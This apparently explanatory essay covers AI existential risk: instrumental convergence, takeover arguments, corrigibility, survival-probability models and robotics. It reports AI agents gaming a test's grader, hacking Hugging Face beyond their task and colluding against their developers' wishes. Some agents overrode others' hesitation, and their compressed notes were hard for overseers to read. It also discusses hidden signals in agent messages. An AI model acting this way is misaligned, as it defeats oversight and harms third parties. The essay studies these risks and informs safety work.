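A strange goal is not necessarily dangerous. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described "basic AI drives" in 2008, linked strange goals to danger by arguing that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Müller and Cannon retell Omohundro's later example of a computer whose only goal is to maximize its chess performance. The computer works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play, and that it has to survive to play at all. It might conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to achieve its goal.

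Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. He thinks people have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and machines did not. Bostrom also thinks that an AI need not share the motives that evolution gave people. The chess computer has no drive to dominate, but it seeks power because power is useful for chess. They therefore disagree about whether usefulness alone would make an AI seize control.

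That depends on the goal and on the odds. Suppose an AI wants only to finish one task, and has a 95% chance of doing so if it behaves. If it seized control of the world, the chance would rise to 99.9%, but if it tried and failed, its developers would shut it down and the task would never get done. Trying is worthwhile only if:

chance of a successful takeover × 99.9% > 95%

The takeover would need a better than 95% chance of success. But if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects to make a million if it behaves and a trillion if it takes over, it should try even if the chance of success is only slightly better than one in a million. LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't create a drive for power by itself, but an intelligent system with an open-ended goal could have a reason to seek power.

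### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis when "intelligence" means skill at finding means to an end. They also accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. But they argue that these claims can't be combined into an argument for existential risk, because "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would escape human control because it had general intelligence, like ours but greater, and general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals.

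In their view, using the narrower meaning throughout doesn't help. Game-playing programs already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they are harmless because they consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous when it starts to think about electricity and people. But if it can think about things outside the game, why couldn't it also consider whether chess matters that much?

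Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. The usual argument assumes that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

Dung replies that the program could have the second thought without acting on it. A paperclip maker might write excellent papers on ethics and understand why people object to its plans. But giving up its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so changing it would be a mistake by its only standard. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that an AI's final goal might be more like our basic drives, such as wanting oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of.

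Dung argues that moral internalism should not reassure us that a superintelligence would behave well. Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being motivated to do it. If they are right, and if there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it might seem bound to act on them. Dung answers that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said.

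Dung's reply shows that an AI could have both great general intelligence and a terrible goal. But it assumes that the agent has one fixed goal and judges everything else by it, including any change to that goal. People are not much like that, and it is unclear whether language models are. An AI that did reflect on its goals might still not change them in our favour. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

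They don't conclude that AI is safe, either. They expect that highly capable AI with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge they may have made a mistake.

### Death as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Soares present a less abstract case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a review published that November, sets out its core roughly as follows:

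1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such AIs most want is a world that humans would consider basically valueless.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind could take over the world and get what they most want.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will take over and create a basically valueless world.

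None of these steps requires an AI to hate people. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that a very capable AI would rearrange the world for its own purposes and "we die as a side effect". Similarly, people who flood a valley to make a reservoir kill the beetles that live there without having anything against them.

Today's AIs are mostly helpful, but Soares doesn't find this reassuring. AIs would behave helpfully in training whether they cared about the right things or about something that merely overlaps with them there, so he thinks this behaviour favours neither theory.

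Soares looks instead at cases where the theories make different predictions. He mentions chatbots that encourage users who are losing touch with reality. If asked what to do for a person in that state, such a chatbot correctly answers that the person should get some sleep. When talking to such a person, it may flatter them instead. Soares takes this as evidence of a drive that nobody asked for.

Carlsmith objects that people worried about alignment often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easy.

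Both views can be partly right. Suppose that an AI with the right motives would behave well in 95% of unfamiliar situations, and one with strange motives in 70%. A good result multiplies the odds that an AI has the right motives by 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36. A bad result divides them by 30 ÷ 5, or 6. We learn much more from one failure than from one success, but six independent successes slightly outweigh one failure, since 1.36⁶ is more than 6. We would learn little from any of these results about what an AI would do if it had a real chance to take over, because no AI has been in that situation.

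### Why small differences might matter

The second step, from strange drives to a valueless world, relies on the fragility of value. This is the idea that if an AI's values are even slightly wrong, and it optimizes the world for them hard enough, almost nothing people care about will be left.

As an example, suppose people value comfort and freedom, a society has 100 units of effort to divide between them, and the value of the result is:

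value = comfort × freedom

Suppose 100 units are split between comfort and freedom, and the total value is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that cared only about comfort and had a little influence might shift the split to 60 and 40, which gives 2,400, a loss of 4%. With complete control, it would choose 100 and 0, and the value would be zero. But if the value were comfort *plus* freedom, every split would be worth 100, and the AI's mistake would not reduce it. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on how its parts combine as well as on how wrong the AI is.

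This argument applies to human minds as well as alien ones. Carlsmith describes the worry about alien AIs as one version of an older worry that an AI's motives have to be "exactly right", and points out that the usual arguments for fragility would also apply to slight differences between people. An all-powerful human with one bad blind spot might do as much damage as a machine.

Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for the sake of argument, but he questions whether such an AI would try to take over. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so the AI could always do slightly better by using "a little more matter and energy".

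However, an AI might have few preferences. Carlsmith notes that it could end up caring only about some strange version of reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that unintended motives would take few resources to satisfy. It suggests that if an AI only wants a high score from a grader, developers could simply let it have one.

Even if one preference is open-ended, the AI's other motives could outweigh it. Many people would always like more money, but few rob banks. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have effectively no downside for the AI, so any benefit would be enough to motivate one. He sees no reason to assume this of the less powerful systems that will come first, though it may be true of a vastly superior intelligence.

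### Does training on human writing help?

Many people expect AIs to absorb human values from the human material used to train them. In Carlsmith's careful version of this view, an AI learns what helpfulness and honesty mean early in its training, so those concepts are available when developers start to shape its motives. Our ancestors, by contrast, couldn't evolve a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

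He adds that when AIs deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they mostly did so for recognizable reasons, such as completing a task or being helpful. As of November 2025, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal.

An AI can know what people value without valuing it, though, as chatbots that flatter vulnerable users illustrate. If the persona selection model is right, AIs can learn bad characters as well as good ones from human writing. Human data therefore makes humanlike goals more likely but doesn't ensure good ones. Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that current AIs' motives would look very strange if people properly understood them.

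### Difference is neither necessary nor sufficient

The question of whether an AI is humanlike can be separated from the question of whether it is dangerous. Every combination is possible:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks like a human | An AI with a dictator's ambition and control of an army's weapons | An AI with a good nurse's character, giving advice in one clinic |
| Thinks unlike a human | Bostrom's paperclip maker | AlphaZero, which can do nothing but choose moves in board games |

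An AI could think like a human and still be dangerous, as human dictators are. It could also work faster than a human dictator and copy itself. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses AGI that works like a human brain, and treats human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for aligning it. Even this kind of AGI would need prosocial motives, and nobody knows what code would produce them.

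Thinking unlike humans isn't enough to make an AI dangerous. AlphaZero does so, but it can act only on a game board. Giving the nurse control of every hospital in the world would make it much more dangerous without changing how it thinks.

Difference still matters because it makes these cases harder to tell apart. People have long experience of judging one another's motives, and they could apply some of it to a humanlike AI, but less of it to an unfamiliar one.

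### How human-like does a safe AI have to be?

Carlsmith argues that the answer depends on what people want the AI for. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could safely let it optimize the whole future, even if it accepted no correction. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but somehow doesn't kill people and take over. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something close to corrigibility: an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue by, for example, resisting shutdown. Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that this is the better near-term aim, but they expect it to fail.

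A sovereign AI would need exactly the right values, and even then it would probably take over, because control of the world is useful for good ends as well as bad ones. Human-like values therefore make it more likely that people would be happy with the result, but they don't solve the problem of control.

Carlsmith considers four features of a corrigible AI's motives. The first is ambition, which is how much the AI wants the power it could gain by going rogue. The other three restrain it: how satisfied it is with its best non-rogue option, how averse it is to the rogue action itself, and how much it fears the consequences of failing. Developers can also limit the AI's options so that rogue plans are unlikely to work. The AI stays safe as long as the restraints are stronger than its ambition in the situations it actually meets.

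Carlsmith puts most weight on aversion to the action itself. He wants AIs to reject rogue actions the way someone who follows a rule against lying rejects lies. If a statement is a lie, she doesn't make it, even if refusing today will predictably lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

He thinks that such a rule could work even if the AI didn't understand it quite as people do. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI would sometimes do things that an honest person wouldn't, but there is no reason to assume that taking over the world would be one of them. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them can't be trusted.

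Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Programs don't recognize cats quite as people do, and carefully altered pictures that would fool no person can fool them, but they still recognize cats in most new photographs. Asking a program for the most catlike image possible would be a harder test of its concept of a cat, because it would search for whatever extreme case the concept allows. Carlsmith believes that following a rule is more like recognizing cats, while optimizing the future is more like searching for the most catlike image.

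This is a strong objection to the claim that alien motives make catastrophe almost certain. An AI that behaves strangely in some situations won't necessarily seek power in the situations that matter. But the comparison with cats is limited, because people can correct a program's mistakes about pictures and may not be able to correct a takeover. Even a program that is right 99.99% of the time will make about 100 mistakes in a million pictures. Carlsmith agrees that AIs capable of destroying the world need radically higher standards of reliability.

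He also describes ways rules could fail. An AI with an ambitious goal might look for a plan that is just as harmful but technically allowed, such as taking over without telling a lie. Developers would also have to give each rule the right weight. If a rule is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, and if it is too strong, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. A more intelligent AI might come to understand the world in new terms, so that its old concept of lying no longer applied properly. The first two problems could also arise in an AI with thoroughly human concepts.

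Developers can safely test an AI only where it has no real chance to go rogue, so they have to predict what it will do when it does have one. The less its motives resemble ours, the harder that is to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

Carlsmith thinks the gap could be smaller. Developers might make an AI smarter only in settings where it can't go rogue, then test it extensively before giving it more freedom. They might also keep checking a random sample of its work, so it couldn't tell which actions they would see. These measures would take time and discipline, and a company racing its competitors might skip them.

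Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still called it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, poorly understood drives to stop an AI smarter than humans from seizing power, even though he was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay. He hopes that instruction-following AIs of intermediate ability can help researchers find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

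### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite question and ask how humanity might avoid destruction. (Cappelen also co-wrote the work on alien content.) They consider an argument with two premises: AIs will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which could happen in four main ways:

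- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AIs from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these AIs do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The model treats these stories as four layers of protection, and humanity dies only if all of them fail. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Then:

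chance of destruction = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and at 10% each, it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The layers can also have different chances of failing. If these are 90% for the technical plateau, 80% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 60% for oversight, the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

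Disagreements about each layer therefore compound when the estimates are multiplied. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these estimates differ by a factor of nine at each layer, and by a factor of 6,561 overall.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the one-in-10,000 estimate unreasonable because every story about how humanity survives faces serious difficulties. A technical plateau would have to last even if AIs helped to design better AIs. A ban would require rivals to stop racing. Alignment would have to succeed despite competition for resources, and AIs may resist human control. Even if an AI wanted nothing from us and left Earth, we would not be safe for long, because companies would build another one that they could use.

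Oversight has to work for a very long time, which is hard even if the yearly risk of failure is small. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The yearly risk would have to keep falling for people to be safe, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when AI abilities improve faster than safety.

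They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5% or so. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will hold still accepts a 20% chance that none will. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time in those cases, since 20% × 25% = 5%.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on several assumptions:

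- **What counts as destruction.** Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't include AIs that govern humanity but leave people free in their personal lives, which many would consider a disaster. They look ahead a few thousand years, so their figures are not forecasts for this century. They also leave open how destruction would happen, whether through a single weapon or gradual economic decline.
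- **How the failures are related.** The formula doesn't require the layers to be independent, but each number has to take the earlier failures into account. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing when considered separately, but always fail together because an AI that deceives its trainers also deceives its overseers. The correct chance that oversight fails after alignment has failed is then 100%, and the chance of destruction doubles from 6.25% to 12.5%.
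- **How many layers there are.** A 50% chance for each layer sounds neutral, but two layers at 50% would give 25% and eight would give 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add other survival stories, as well as the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first.

The model is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. It can't supply the probabilities, and a precise answer such as 21.6% is no more reliable than the guesses that went into it.

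None of the four layers refers to alien minds, and some of the difficulties would arise with humanlike ones. For example, Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to train AIs to promote their own success, often at the expense of other people. This familiar human goal could still bring AIs into conflict with humans.

Alien thinking can change the odds at particular layers. Suppose it makes motives harder to shape and plans harder to detect, so that alignment and oversight each have a 30% chance of success instead of 50%. The chance of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 12.25% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7). But if the same strangeness alarmed governments enough to raise the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 70%, the chance of destruction would fall to 7.35%.

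## What do robots and large groups of agents add?

Most of the evidence so far comes from single models that produce text or play games, but companies are also putting models in control of robots and running thousands of copies side by side. Both changes give AI more ways to affect the world. Working in large groups could make AI think less like humans, while controlling robots might make it think either more or less like them.

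### Does thought depend on a body?

According to the theory of embodied cognition, an animal's body shapes how it thinks. A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein supports a modest version of this. They raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and its steps pulled along a second kitten riding in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to judge depth normally. The other kitten didn't put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface.

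The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson went further and argued that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience, which is why we say that prices "rise" and listeners "grasp" a point. If they are right, a mind that had never lifted or held anything would lack the foundations of much human thought. Language models are a problem for this view because they use such expressions fluently without a body. Its defenders can answer that the models learned the expressions from people who have bodies.

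The theory implies that a robot with a human shape and human senses might come to think more like a person than a chatbot does, while a machine with different senses and limbs might think less like a person.

Developers of humanoid robots have a practical reason to use human data. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure said that its robots had completed 56% of trials of household chores, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Such data is easier to apply to a machine with two arms and hands than to a drone. But copying how a person makes a bed doesn't give a robot that person's reasons for wanting it made. Robots also never get hungry or ill, and those experiences may matter more to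 human thought than the shape of human hands.

Robot minds also differ from animal minds in that one model can control several bodies. *LM-X* (2026) tested a single model on four kinds of robot. After further training on two tasks with a body absent from its pretraining, the model succeeded in 32 of 40 trials (80%), with 20 trials per task, compared with 29 (72.5%) for a rival model. The difference is small, but both models adapted to an unfamiliar body. If bodies do shape thought, nobody knows how a mind that can change bodies would think.

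### Other senses

Machines can also have senses that people lack. Whether these senses give them alien concepts depends partly on how they learn. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Brian Lee, Emily Mayhew and colleagues trained a network to predict from a molecule's structure how people would describe its smell. Although the network receives molecular structures rather than smells, its map of smells resembles the human one because it learned from human descriptions.

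Carolina Higuera and colleagues used no such descriptions to train *Sparsh* (2024), a system for touch. Their data came from artificial fingertips in which a tiny camera films a soft surface as it presses against things. The network learned largely by predicting what was missing from partly hidden images. Nothing in this procedure required it to form human categories such as "rough" or "slippery". Yet the researchers could use its representations to estimate force and detect slipping, two concepts people understand. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this, although the researchers chose to test for quantities they already knew.

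People can understand things they can't sense. Bees see ultraviolet light, which humans can't see but have understood for two centuries. Unfamiliar senses are therefore good evidence of alien abilities, but not of concepts that people can't form.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such a model takes in camera images and a written instruction, then outputs commands that move the robot. Developers hope it will apply what it has learned to objects and rooms it was not trained on.

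Robots' success rates vary greatly with the task. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports a success rate of 78.8% across four tasks with real robots. In simulated household tasks, its model completed 80.8% of familiar single actions and 60.0% of familiar combinations, but only 30.6% of combinations it had not practised. Its overall score was 58.1%, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports 57.4% on the same benchmark for a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from real robots. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested models on a cheap robot arm and found that several could move a pen 70–95% of the time, but none sorted objects by colour more than 10% of the time.

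Robots do much better in factories, where the job stays the same. Xiaomi says its humanoid's success rate at feeding nuts to a car production line rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how it counted attempts or how often a technician had to help. The news site Lebanon24 reports that the robot maker AgiBot claims a 99.99% success rate on more than 60,000 inspection and handling tasks over six days.

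The last few percentage points of reliability matter because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, a robot will complete all 20 without an error only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 99.99% per step, it will do so 99.8% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they are usually good at noticing and fixing them.

Humanoid robots can also be slow and inflexible. In one Chinese factory, they take 35–40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina loaded 90,000 metal parts but performed no other operation. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. These machines are far from the self-copying robots Joy warned about.

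The number of humanoid robots is growing fast from a low base. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. About five million industrial robots of all kinds were in operation in 2025.

### Could an AI cause extinction without robots?

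Butler thought that machines would treat people well because the machines would need people for repair and reproduction. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a modern version of this argument in an essay in Noema magazine. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI can't currently do any of these on its own.

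AI depends on people to mine metals, operate power stations, build chip factories and lay cables. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognize this and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

They concede that an AI might decide to kill us if all this work, including the logistics, were automated. But they expect automation to take a long time, and they see each major step as a checkpoint where people could intervene. They also see checkpoints in military and energy policy, since governments would have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction and people would have to build the data centres that AI needs to expand.

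The state of robotics supports their view that full automation is not close. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to do the more technical jobs in car manufacturing, such as assembling wiring, for at least another eight years. But factories can be automated without humanoids, and conventional robot arms already do much of the welding.

A checkpoint also protects people only if someone is willing to stop there. At an industrial fair in Shanghai in September 2026, companies showed robots assembling AI servers and inserting the kind of components data centres use. One system for installing memory cards was already working in a factory. Each company has an ordinary commercial reason to automate its part of the supply chain, and no single step looks like the one that makes people dispensable.

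Even while AI depends on people, it may not need them to be free, or need all eight billion of them. If an AI kept a workforce alive to run its power stations, humanity would still have lost control of its future. An AI might also kill people it needed, either because it planned badly or because its goal didn't require it to survive for long.

To show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, Richards and colleagues cite a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, which scientists believe plants helped to cause by changing the atmosphere. The example also shows that an organism can destroy much of life on Earth without hands, hostility or an understanding of what it is doing.

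To outlive humanity, an AI would need to replace human labour before its equipment wore out. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years (0.9⁶·⁵ ≈ 0.5). It would have roughly that long to build its own chip factories, provided it could also keep the electricity on. This looks hopeless with today's robots, but it might be possible with millions of robots that could repair one another.

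The other reply is that AI can act without machines of its own. Pachocki expects agents to gain access to all but the most secure computer infrastructure and to affect much of the world "even without a physical body". He also predicts that some will pursue their own objectives and get people to cooperate by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them.

Richards and colleagues anticipate the objection about manipulation. They recommend countering the deception that AI already makes possible with public education and software similar to anti-phishing tools. These measures would help against fraud, but an AI could also get help from people it hasn't deceived. Someone who accepts a well-paid job maintaining a data centre may not care whether a person or an AI is paying.

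Extinction therefore doesn't require robots, but an AI without them would need people's help for longer and would have more trouble surviving afterwards. That dependence would protect people most against an AI that wants a long future and understands what it needs to have one, and less against a weapon, an accident or a gradual loss of control.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents acting together against their developers' wishes, and it involved no robots. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag". The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

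In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them.

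It started when an agent stuck on one of the test's impossible tasks left a note asking for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. After that, they mostly tried to fool this grader. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

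OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags, so the attack was pointless as a way to raise their scores.

The agents organized themselves quickly. One agent, which had more computing budget left than most, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents set up personal mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared projects. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys.

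Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. An agent had to end its run to test how the grader behaved, and it would never see the result. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Ethical hesitation did sometimes limit the group's actions. An agent with access to somebody's email account asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset, and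 they decided against it.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. It had taught some agents to delegate work to one another, and believes they extended this to situations where they were not allowed to communicate. Such messages became more common during one training run. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised", because companies increasingly design agents to collaborate.

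### What a group can do that one agent can't

The incident is a real example of instrumental convergence. The agents had many different tasks, but they sought the same things: internet access, passwords and control of computers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 66 expressed a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. An ordinary goal, passing a test, was enough to produce this behavior, and some of the agents cheated on a larger scale than any student could.

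Rare behaviour is also almost certain to occur in a large enough group. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 would try to contact others without permission. Someone testing a single agent would probably see nothing wrong, but among 10,000 agents, the chance that none would try is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Once one agent starts a message board, others that would never have started one can join it. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had already been active on the board for some hours soon took part.

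A large group of agents may not hold many independent opinions, however. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so they had much the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. They held on to a false belief about the grader for days. Human groups can do this too, but their members aren't nearly all copies of one person.

The agents did not act as a single mind, though, and OpenAI writes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced that it would go ahead with a risky plan unless somebody objected, then allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

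Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but their evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could redact confidential information, though they say they disclosed any omissions important to their conclusions. There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and can't rule out that it misled them. As with Claude Mythos 5, the reasoning in the transcripts may not be what caused the agents to act.

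The case shows that AI agents can organize themselves effectively without being asked to, and that their developer may not notice in time. OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, and then delayed some of its training. The case doesn't show that the agents wanted power over people or could have kept it. Many of their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack faded.

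### Codes that people can't read

If agents developed a private language, people might be unable to follow a group's plans even while watching its messages. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues trained two simple agents together on a guessing game. One saw an object's colour, shape and style. The other had to find out two of these properties by exchanging initially meaningless symbols with the first. Both agents received a reward when the answer was right.

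The agents became almost perfect at the game, but usually without inventing words for "red" or "square". There were only 64 possible objects, so with enough symbols, they could use something like a codebook, with a separate entry for each object. Something closer to human language emerged only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory. A patient observer could still have decoded such a small system by listing which symbol went with which object, but that would not be practical for agents that discuss everything people discuss.

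Starting with a human language doesn't solve the problem. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela took one agent that translated French into English and another that translated English into German, then trained them together, rewarding only the final German. The German improved, but the English got worse as a translation of the French. An extra reward for fluent English made the sentences read better without reliably preserving their meaning. Tying the English to pictures as well helped. In both experiments, the agents earned rewards for completing a task that didn't require a person to understand their messages.

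The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote in a compressed form of English. The note that started the main message board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". PHASEONE was short for the software the agent had to attack, and the number identified the weakness. "No consumer" meant that the rest of the program never used the faulty output. The agents' tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so starting with "zz" put messages at the top.

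Investigators often found such notes hard to interpret without a lot of context, while other agents seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. So far, the notes are shorthand that people can work out.

Agents' messages might also carry information beyond the meaning of their words. The number-sequence experiments showed that training on harmless-looking text from one model can make another misaligned. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that xeno-representations could spread through a group of agents while remaining only partly visible in their messages. Nobody has shown that this happened in July. Researchers could look for hidden information by paraphrasing the messages before delivering them. If the agents then coordinated much less well, the original wording must have carried something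 that the paraphrase lost, though it might be only an ordinary technical detail.

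## How likely must the danger be before it calls for action?

The evidence so far neither proves nor rules out that AI will end humanity. According to premise 5, people should take precautions anyway. But people can't guard against every disaster they can imagine, so they need a rule for deciding which dangers justify which precautions. Some rules use probabilities, while others apply when nobody knows the probabilities.

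### Comparing the cost with the expected loss

The simplest rule compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it is likely to prevent. The precaution is worthwhile if:

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

If caution means giving up 1% of everything at stake, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. A fall from 5% to 3% would justify that sacrifice, but a fall from 5% to 4.5% would not.

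The rule depends on how much a precaution reduces the risk, which may depend little on the size of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 50% and a ban would leave it there because rival countries would ignore it, the ban achieves nothing. If the chance is only 0.1% but a cheap test would remove most of it, the test may be well worth doing. Someone can therefore think AI is very dangerous and still oppose a particular precaution, or think it is fairly safe and support one.

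The answer also depends on whether future lives count. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligent AI would prevent all of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then save more lives than it lost only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. But if extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, the 60 million deaths would be less than 0.06% of the lives at stake, and cutting the risk by 0.06 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay.

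### "Big bang, low bar"

The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The title of the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sums up this principle. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI already causes. He wants people to deal with both the possible catastrophe and the present harms. He objects that the editors dismissed the warnings of leading AI scientists without the expertise to show that those warnings were almost certainly wrong.

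Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions set their standards of proof by asking which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home one who has could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who wants to investigate it.

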